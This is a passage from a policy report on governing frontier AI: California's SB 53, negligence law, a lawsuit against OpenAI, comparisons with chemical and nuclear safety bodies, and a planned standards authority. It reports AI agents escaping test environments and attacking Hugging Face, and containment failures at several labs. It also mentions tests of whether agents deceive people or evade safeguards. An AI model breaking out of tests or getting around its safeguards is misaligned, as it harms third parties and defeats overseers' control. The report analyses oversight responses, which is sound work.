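| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026 | Auditor licensed by CAISI | Its own framework and what is adequate for catastrophic risks |

None of the laws now in force lets an auditor fail a company for setting its threshold too high. Until one does, the Forum's papers matter more for what companies put in the frameworks that auditors check than for what auditors demand.

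### Carrying out California's law

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how California should implement SB 53. It argues that companies should design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, because they hold most of the technical expertise, while government bodies verify their claims. The report treats several basic choices as still open a year after the law passed, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

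So far the law has done more to support trust than verification. The state receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model. Ziosi and colleagues say that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment, and that SB 53 should not be the final step. To verify claims, the state also needs something to check them against. If frameworks included details such as sample sizes and pass marks, officials could do this even without an official standard.

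The report has connections to the industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, has since moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, has moved to OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, now works for the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53. The report discloses all three moves. They show how few people have this expertise and how easily companies and governments draw on the same ones, but they are not evidence of bias.

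A week later California's government proposed to go much further. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Newsom compared the federal government's reliance on the industry to letting the fox guard the henhouse. Four experts from outside the large developers had advised on the proposals.

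Verification organisations would have a larger role under this plan. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, says that licensed organisations would have to turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state would set the goal and leave the changing technical details to specialists. If those specialists were independent, this would answer the objection that official standards go out of date.

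CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that under the proposals, the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that was not independent or competent enough. The panel also suggested that officials consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting them choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told the California Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so the need for access can create this pressure even without fees.

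Such a system could still draw on the Forum's papers, but they would have to compete with work by METR, academics and government institutes, and agreement among the companies would no longer settle what the standards are. This would require new legislation. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the statement CalMatters quotes does not mention state standards.

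### Industry custom in the courts

SB 53 explicitly leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so someone harmed by an AI model can still sue its developer for negligence, which broadly means failing to take reasonable care. In such a case, the industry's usual practice is evidence of what reasonable care involves, but it is not conclusive.

The classic decision is *The T.J. Hooper*, from a federal appeals court in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. If the crews had heard the warnings, they could have taken shelter, as other tugs did. The owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios.

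Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable. He accepted that common practice usually matches reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new and available devices. Courts, not the industry, ultimately decide what care requires. He added that there was no settled custom, because some tugs had radio receivers and others did not. If some owners had thought receivers necessary, the court could say that they were right and the others too slow.

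The decision concerned shipping and does not bind California's state courts, but the same principle applies there. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors may consider customs and practices, but these do not necessarily determine what a reasonable person would have done.

Suppose that a developer follows every Forum paper, and its tests neither prove nor rule out that a new model gives novices significant help with a biological weapon. The Forum's biosafety paper leaves the meaning of "significant" to the developer, which decides that the model has not crossed the threshold and releases it without extra safeguards. A novice then uses the model in an attack, and the victims sue.

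The developer could cite the papers as evidence that it acted as careful companies do. The victims could reply that several companies had added safeguards in the same situation in 2025, and that Anthropic had described the cost of its safeguards as reasonable. Under Hand's reasoning, a court could easily find that these companies were right and the developer was too slow. Like the radio, the safeguards were available and affordable, and following the Forum would not excuse the developer for failing to add them.

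The victims would also have to show that the safeguards would probably have stopped this attacker, who might have found the same help elsewhere or used a jailbreak. Causation was much simpler in *The T.J. Hooper*, because a forecast would have given the crews a clear reason to seek shelter. In addition, the victims would have to persuade the court that a developer owes a duty to strangers when a criminal misuses its product, which courts have not settled for AI models.

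The link is also simpler when a developer's own agents break out of a test and damage another company. Hand later suggested, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), that a precaution is required when its cost is lower than the expected harm it prevents. Imagine that an independent monitoring system costs $300,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of a $50 million accident from 2% to 0.5%. The expected saving is

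(0.02 − 0.005) × $50 million = $750,000 a year.

On these figures, a careful developer would install the system even if no Forum paper mentioned it and no competitor had one. If the system cost $2 million, the same reasoning would not require it. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but the comparison shows why the radio was an easy case and why much of AI safety will be harder. Calculating a confidence interval costs almost nothing, whereas a trial with hundreds of novices may cost a great deal and still give an unclear answer.

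A plaintiff could also use the Forum's papers to show that the defendant did less than careful developers do. The optional wording again protects companies, because it is difficult to fall short of advice about what one "may" consider. The papers' warnings are more useful to a plaintiff, since they show which dangers the member companies knew about.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The first major test may be a lawsuit that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

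According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. These older laws can apply to harms far smaller than the catastrophic risks defined in SB 53, which start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The possible consequences are also greater than a $1 million fine. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he describes.

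OpenAI told the press that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". There is some truth in this, since Anthropic's models had also broken out of tests in 2026. Although the statement was not a legal defence, it resembles the tug owner's argument in *The T.J. Hooper* that others in the trade were no better. *The T.J. Hooper* is a negligence case and this suit is not, but a court may be just as reluctant to accept an industry's own habits as an excuse.

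OpenAI would have a better argument if it said that nobody yet knew how to prevent such escapes, since a company cannot be behind in adopting a precaution that does not exist. Bonta answers that OpenAI ignored or missed signs before the attack that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it had strict controls and constant oversight. If he can prove this, it will matter little whether perfect isolation was technically possible, because OpenAI could have stopped the tests.

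The Forum's work could become evidence on this point. OpenAI was a founding member, and the Forum warned in April 2025 about unexpected behaviour in tests, so the company would have difficulty arguing that it could not have foreseen the danger. But the Forum's advice on isolation was too general to help the court much in deciding what OpenAI should have done next.

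## What industry-run safety bodies achieved in chemicals and nuclear power

A company accused of carelessness may point to its membership of a safety association, but how much that should count depends on whether such associations make their members safer. The chemical and nuclear industries provide evidence. American chemical companies that joined their association's safety programme did not cut pollution faster than companies that stayed out. The nuclear industry's association has a better reputation, but it inspects plants, grades them and reports serious problems to a public regulator.

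### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of people with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it compulsory for all members. The association had about 180 members a decade later.

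The programme had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies should set up rather than the results they should achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, so a company could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

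The Public Interest Research Group tested the programme in 1992 by calling 192 facilities with nine questions about policies that members had to make public, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. The association introduced peer reviews in 1996. When the group repeated the calls in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the information.

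### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. US plants had to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate. They then checked whether members or non-members improved faster.

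Members were dirtier than similar firms to begin with, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. On a scale where 1 is roughly the typical spread among similar plants, members fell behind by 0.045 a year (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.07). This estimate could be misleading if members differed from other firms in some way the researchers had not measured. A second model, which compared each firm with itself over time, gave a larger gap of 0.070, but the interval included zero. That estimate relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to say that the programme had made things worse, but were more confident that it had not helped.

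The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period, so a member could truthfully have reported great progress under Responsible Care. Only the comparison with non-members cast doubt on the programme's contribution to the decline.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed the fact that firms choose whether to join the programme. If firms with the hardest pollution problems join to get help, a simple comparison of members and non-members makes the programme look worse than it is. They therefore used factors that affect a firm's decision to join but should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, political pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but would not by itself clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana. The method fails if Dow uses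 what it learns at the New Jersey plant to clean up the Louisiana one.

They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to more than three years of lost progress. The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no average effect in most tests and an increase of 7–9% in several. Neither version found the average reduction that the programme had promised.

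The results for accidents were better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. Another method gave only 0.66 per 100, which would be about 15% of the same starting rate. Li and colleagues found no significant reduction between 1995 and 2010, so the benefit may have been limited to the early years.

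A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on neighbours. If the same applies to AI, the Forum's advice should work best on problems that hurt the developer, such as the theft of a model. It would do less to reduce the risk that a customer uses a model to attack someone else.

### What compulsory certification changed

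The chemical association approved outside certification in 2002 and made it compulsory from 2005. Every member had to be certified by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later cited a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme.

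Third-party certification had less effect than its supporters had hoped. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results do not rule out a small benefit, but they suggest that outside checks alone may not fix a weak programme.

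This may be because the certifiers checked a company's management practices, and a company can be well organized while setting itself low goals. Illinois's planned audits have the same weakness, because they would check AI developers against the developers' own frameworks.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Like the Forum, INPO is a non-profit whose members fund it and fill its board. It is far larger, with about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, about 33 times the Forum's revenue in 2025.

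The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. Its 2011 report, in the chapter *Changing Business as Usual*, describes four features that gave INPO influence:

- **Peer inspection.** A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years, and spent two weeks there. Some were INPO's own staff and others came from other companies, but never from the one under inspection.
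- **Ratings.** INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the companies' chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot.
- **Insurance.** The industry's mutual insurer could see the grades and charged lower premiums for the best sites. A company that left INPO risked losing its cover.
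- **A public regulator.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) carried out its own inspections and could shut a plant. INPO told it about serious problems at particular plants.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how oversight by INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety body, worked together with regulation by the NRC. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems at the plant, including staff asleep on the job, and the company's response did not satisfy them. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. When the company proposed a plan to restart, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

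INPO did not have this authority from the start. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged it in its first five years, and a review by senior executives then strengthened it. The Forum is only three years old, so its form may still change.

The best-known account of INPO's success is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the industry's belief that an accident at one plant would threaten every company. According to King and Lenox, Rees also attributed the success to the small number of companies, the limits that regulation placed on competition between them, and the NRC's role as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

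American nuclear plants became safer, with far fewer emergency shutdowns, but it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed. Every company with a nuclear plant belongs to it, so researchers have no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was changing its rules at the same time. The statistical evidence that INPO worked is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution.

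INPO has also missed serious problems. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found extensive corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, calls the corrosion the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. According to course material on MIT OpenCourseWare, the plant held INPO's top rating.

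Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear safety specialist and critic of the industry, argued that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) "has failed repeatedly", citing Davis-Besse and several other plants as evidence. INPO's standards are stricter than those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so a declining plant fails INPO's standards first. Lochbaum reasoned that if INPO were effective, it would correct the decline before the plant broke the NRC's rules.

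This is a good argument against relying on INPO alone, but it does not show that INPO is useless, because the list would not include plants that INPO corrected in time. Lochbaum agreed that plants were performing better than in the past, and credited both the industry and the NRC. The NRC did no better than INPO at Davis-Besse, which it also rated one of the country's top plants (Lochbaum 2016, *Rapid Regulator Response*).

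A respected industry body can also become a reason to weaken public oversight. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC plans to reduce plant inspections, and that its chair justifies many of its changes by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors takes part in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. If INPO works partly because a strong regulator backs it, fewer public inspections could make it less effective.

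### How the Forum compares

| | Responsible Care before certification | INPO around 2010 | The Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects members | Self-assessment, with peer review from 1996 | Every site, every two years | Not among its published activities |
| Rates members | Members reported their own progress | Grades shown to all chief executives | Not among its published activities |
| Penalises members | Could expel them, but had not by the 2000 study | Peer pressure, with effects on insurance | No known expulsion |
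| Has a regulator behind it | No regulator enforced the codes | Reported serious problems to the NRC | Does not answer to a public body |

On the public evidence, the Forum is much closer to early Responsible Care than to INPO. Nothing it has published suggests that it checks how well its members' safety reviews work, and Anthropic's change to its pause commitment had no visible effect on the company's membership.

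INPO does not formally answer to a public body either, unlike FINRA, the American stockbrokers' self-regulator, which a federal agency supervises. But INPO's worst findings reach an agency that can shut down a plant. The Forum could copy this arrangement without becoming a regulator by agreeing to tell the EU's AI Office or its American counterpart when a member ignores a serious danger.

The Forum shares one of INPO's advantages, a small membership. Six companies can watch each other more easily than 180 can. But they compete much harder than electricity companies did, and they depend less on each other's safety. While Claude Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic's competitors could keep selling their models. A large enough disaster would probably change this, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power.

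The Forum mainly writes guidance, and the American Petroleum Institute is a closer match for that work than bodies that supervise their members. The US government adopted the institute's technical standards as regulations for offshore drilling. Industry officials told the Deepwater Horizon commission that these standards had increasingly become the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet. The commission blamed the institute's conflicting roles as technical expert and lobbyist. The Forum's no-lobbying policy reduces this problem, but a paper that needs the agreement of six competitors can still end up with advice that suits the least careful of them.

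### What AI developers cannot yet count

The comparison with both older industries is weakest on measuring results. Chemical companies release pollution every year, so researchers could see whether membership in an industry safety body made a difference. An AI catastrophe would be rare, so researchers could learn very little from years without one.

For example, imagine that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and that good guidance would halve it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then

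0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% without the guidance and 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 95% with it.

Ten quiet years would be almost as likely either way, so they could not show that the guidance had worked.

Nuclear meltdowns are rare too, so INPO tracked smaller signs of trouble, such as failures of safety systems and workers' exposure to radiation. AI developers could count severe jailbreaks and escapes from test environments, and record how long each took to contain. Nobody yet knows how well these measures would predict a catastrophe, and Davis-Besse shows that a plant can get good ratings while a serious danger grows.

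Even imperfect incident counts would help if they were public. King and Lenox could do their study only because the law required chemical plants to report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the association. If California published the number and severity of the incidents that each AI developer reports under SB 53, researchers could begin to compare the Forum's members with other developers, though with so few companies they would need years to learn much.

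## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning a second body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It might inspect its members, grade them or report them to a regulator, none of which the Forum appears to do. They have modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA gets most of its power from compulsory membership and from having a public agency above it, and the plan for SAFA so far includes neither.

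### From an essay to a working group

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who was running Google DeepMind at the time. In July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed that the United States set up a standards body under federal oversight. Industry would pay most of the cost, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The process would have four steps:

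1. The body sets benchmark scores that mark a model as "Frontier-class" and updates them as models improve. Weaker models are exempt.
2. A developer with a frontier-class model shares it with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in fields such as cyber security and biology, working with federal agencies and the US National Labs on national security. It may also test whether an AI agent deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
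4. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weaknesses.

Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the US, and the rule could cover foreign and open models too. Developers would help design the early tests. Later the authority would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

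Common secret tests would make it easier to compare companies, whose published cyber benchmarks rarely overlap. The proposed timing is less convincing. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, is appropriate for most evaluations. A full 30-day review would be just long enough, but "up to 30 days" also allows a one-week review. No review shortly before release would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents broke out while the company was still testing them.

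According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman called it thoughtful. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said that he wanted the body running before the end of the year. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations note that Bloomberg reported three days after the essay that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

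The federal part of the plan then stalled. Stan reports that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach consensus within the industry before the government got involved.

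The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they planned to launch the body without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

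By early December there was no reliable public sign that the authority had launched. In the White House accord, the three companies, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised to meet regularly on standards. Those meetings could produce the consensus that the White House asked for, or they could become a rival process with a wider membership.

Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind. He has said he will spend more time on policy. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes him as the best-known technology figure behind the Dumfries House Principles for AI. King Charles presented the principles on 4 December to executives from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. They call for developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles are not meant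 to shape regulation, so they do not replace a standards body.

### What SAFA would add to the Forum's work

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which also relies on The Information, gives the fullest English account of SAFA's planned functions. SAFA would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, define how the companies' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice, set qualifications for independent auditors, and support outside organisations that test models before release.

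The last two functions could fill large gaps in the Forum's papers. The Forum leaves each developer to decide when a model gives novices "significant" help with a biological weapon. SAFA could set a numerical threshold for that help and a minimum number of participants for the trial that measures it. The Forum's report on third-party assessment does not exclude auditors with a financial stake in the developer, but SAFA could refuse to certify them. However, a body that three developers control could set these requirements low, and its certificates would then make weak audits look credible.

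The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some of its members think, with some reason, that the federal testing centre, CAISI, lacks the resources to test them thoroughly. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre also has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research.

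Private money would pay for more tests but would not make them independent. SAFA could partly make up for this by giving the federal centre its test questions and raw results, so that government staff could repeat a sample of the tests. It could also promise to publish every model's results, including the bad ones. Neither step would require an executive order.

The people under consideration for leading roles include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to the federal testing centre, are reportedly possible scientific advisers. Both know the subject well, but both would have conflicts of interest. METR assesses AI companies, so Barnes would advise a body that decides who is qualified to do METR's work. Christiano recently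 joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. According to 李, the working group had not formally approached some of the people on its list.

### Why the companies did not simply expand the Forum

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already had the Forum, an association with staff, a board and a mandate to support standards development. Their plan for another association suggests they did not think the Forum could do this job in its present form.

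The most likely reasons are practical. The Forum's operating revenue was $3 million in 2025, which would not pay for what Hassabis called "large-scale testing". Its papers record what six competitors can agree on, and one of them, Meta, has a chief executive who opposes common safety standards for the industry. A smaller group can move faster. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the three planners either, but Microsoft's leaders endorsed the original proposal, so the two companies' absence probably does not mean that they object.

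There is no published division of labour between the two bodies. 李 describes SAFA as the stronger one, with more power to put its standards into practice and possibly a direct role in testing. One workable arrangement would be for the Forum to keep writing about emerging methods and SAFA to turn the best into requirements. The same companies would then draft the advice, adopt it as a standard and decide who may check that they follow it. An outside majority on SAFA's board would reduce this problem, but the reported plans do not mention one.

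A person who had been involved in the Forum's work doubted that such a body would solve the problem, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating new institutions. The Forum's history gives this view some support, since its founders promised an advisory board in 2023 and apparently never formed it.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for securities firms, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses staff and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the American public to join. FINRA inspects the firms and can fine, suspend or expel those that break its rules.

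The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must submit its rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. A firm can appeal a penalty within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. FINRA's by-laws require more public members than industry members on its board.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA as reported, September 2026 |
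|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all firms that sell securities to the public | Voluntary testing at first, required for US release later | Undecided |
| Rules | Writes them, subject to the SEC | Writes the test protocols, under federal oversight | Would write standards, with no public approval |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | A model that failed could not go on the US market, once the test was required | Not set out |
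| Public supervisor | The SEC | The federal government | None at launch |

Compulsory membership matters because it makes the penalties work. Suppose that a developer can earn an extra $200 million by cutting its safety tests short, and that SAFA has a 25% chance of finding out. A fine *F* outweighs the gain on average only if

0.25 × *F* > $200 million, so *F* > $800 million.

A developer could agree by contract to pay fines of that size, but it could also resign from a voluntary body as soon as a fine seemed likely. A stockbroker that leaves FINRA generally has to stop selling securities to the public, so it remains a member and pays its fines.

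SAFA could find weaker substitutes, all of which depend on others choosing to rely on it. Large customers might refuse to buy models that SAFA had not approved. Insurers might charge the developers of unapproved models more, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer does with poorly rated plants. American state laws could also give SAFA's standards some legal weight through phrases like "industry-consensus best practices".

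A private body with power over its members would probably need public supervision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private organisation may not exercise that kind of government power on its own. The ruling concerned a preliminary order and does not cover AI. But if the law required a model to pass SAFA's tests before release, a developer whose model failed could make the same argument unless a public agency could overrule SAFA.

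Supervision does not guarantee good results either. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board found that its examiners had missed several chances to uncover Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar investment fraud. The SEC's inspector general later found that SEC staff had suspected Stanford since 1997, so both the private regulator and the public agency overseeing it had failed. FINRA is still a much stronger model than the current plan for SAFA, because the public could at least hold a government agency responsible.

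### The companies and their critics

All three planners had asked for government involvement, which makes it hard to dismiss SAFA as a scheme to avoid regulation. Hassabis wanted federal oversight from the start. In June, Amodei announced that Anthropic was releasing a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called on the US government to set formal standards and create a regulator. Some company representatives still hope SAFA will later have a relationship with the government.

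A private body could make a law seem less urgent, whatever the companies intend. The White House's demand for consensus also lets any large developer delay public oversight by refusing to agree.

Meta has refused so far. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), he argues that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. This is partly true, because a developer can lose customers and face lawsuits over an unsafe model. The argument is weaker for harms that fall mainly on third parties, and the chemical industry's safety programme also did worst on those. Fladgate also reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed containment failures in September. Their incentives did not prevent these failures,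 though there is no proof that a standards body would have.

Meta's position may be consistent with its membership of the Forum, since a company can share advice with its competitors and still object to a body that judges its models. 李 reports that the planners expect to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could apply to them if their models reached its threshold.

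Other critics think the plan asks too little of the companies. Stan reports that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Nick Clegg, who had welcomed Meta's entry into the Forum in 2024, also criticised the idea of AI companies policing themselves. Musk suggested that competing developers test each other's models before release. Competitors would have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them, and they would learn a great deal about each other's unreleased products.

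Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In an AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepts that AI needs guardrails but questions who will draft them, who can take part and whom they will benefit. Cohere has published a safety policy but belongs to neither the Forum nor SAFA's planning group, so it could have to meet standards it had no part in writing.

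### Why competitors who agree on standards face antitrust questions

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Price fixing is the obvious example, but a technical standard can also keep a rival out of the market. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. They and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow it lost by 394 to 390. The steel makers said that plastic was a fire hazard, but the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of them because companies with a financial interest had manipulated the process.

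The same thing could happen in AI. A standard might require every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. The requirement would have a good safety reason, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The standard would therefore remove cheaper, open-weight competitors from the market and benefit companies that sell access to closed models. A court would want to know who wrote the standard and whether open-weight developers had a fair chance to object.

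An agreement to slow down would be harder to defend under antitrust law than a testing standard, because it directly limits what companies produce. Under Hassabis's proposal, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if necessary. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. A joint delay to finish a particular safety test might survive this reasoning, but an open-ended promise by several companies to develop models more slowly would be much less likely to.

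Federal oversight would also have helped SAFA with antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that stockbrokers' fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because the SEC had power over the commissions and actively reviewed them. Without a public supervisor, SAFA has neither that possible protection nor the power to compel anyone to join.

Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the leading developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce antitrust law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", or using rules to keep competitors out. His suspicion is reasonable because the companies asking for a waiver are already the market leaders.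 But legal uncertainty is also a problem, and Meserole told Congress that the Forum's members need clearer guidance on what they may share with each other.

A waiver limited to exchanging test methods, results and incident reports seems justified. It should exclude release dates, prices and decisions about who may enter the market. A public agency should have to approve each joint slowdown.

SAFA could also get some protection without a new law. Under a 2004 statute, courts must weigh the benefits of a standards organisation's work against the harm to competition, and an organisation that has notified the government pays actual rather than triple damages. An organisation qualifies only if its procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. The protection does not cover participating companies, but it gives SAFA a good reason to publish its drafts and give smaller developers a vote. The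 Forum's usual process, with no public draft and no known vote, would probably not qualify.

### Public bodies that could write the standard instead

Governments have proposed several arrangements that would give developers less control. In October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute planned to develop best practice with industry. Companies would still help write the guidance, but they would work with a public institute that tests models itself and can challenge their claims about those models. Based on Associated Press figures, the institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, more than 25 times the Forum's 2025 revenue, so it relies much less than the Forum does on the companies' staff for expertise.

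The National reports that the British government also hopes to use its G20 presidency to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing" of countries on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was due to present his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida later in December. It is too early to say who would write the coalition's standards, or whether the United States would join.

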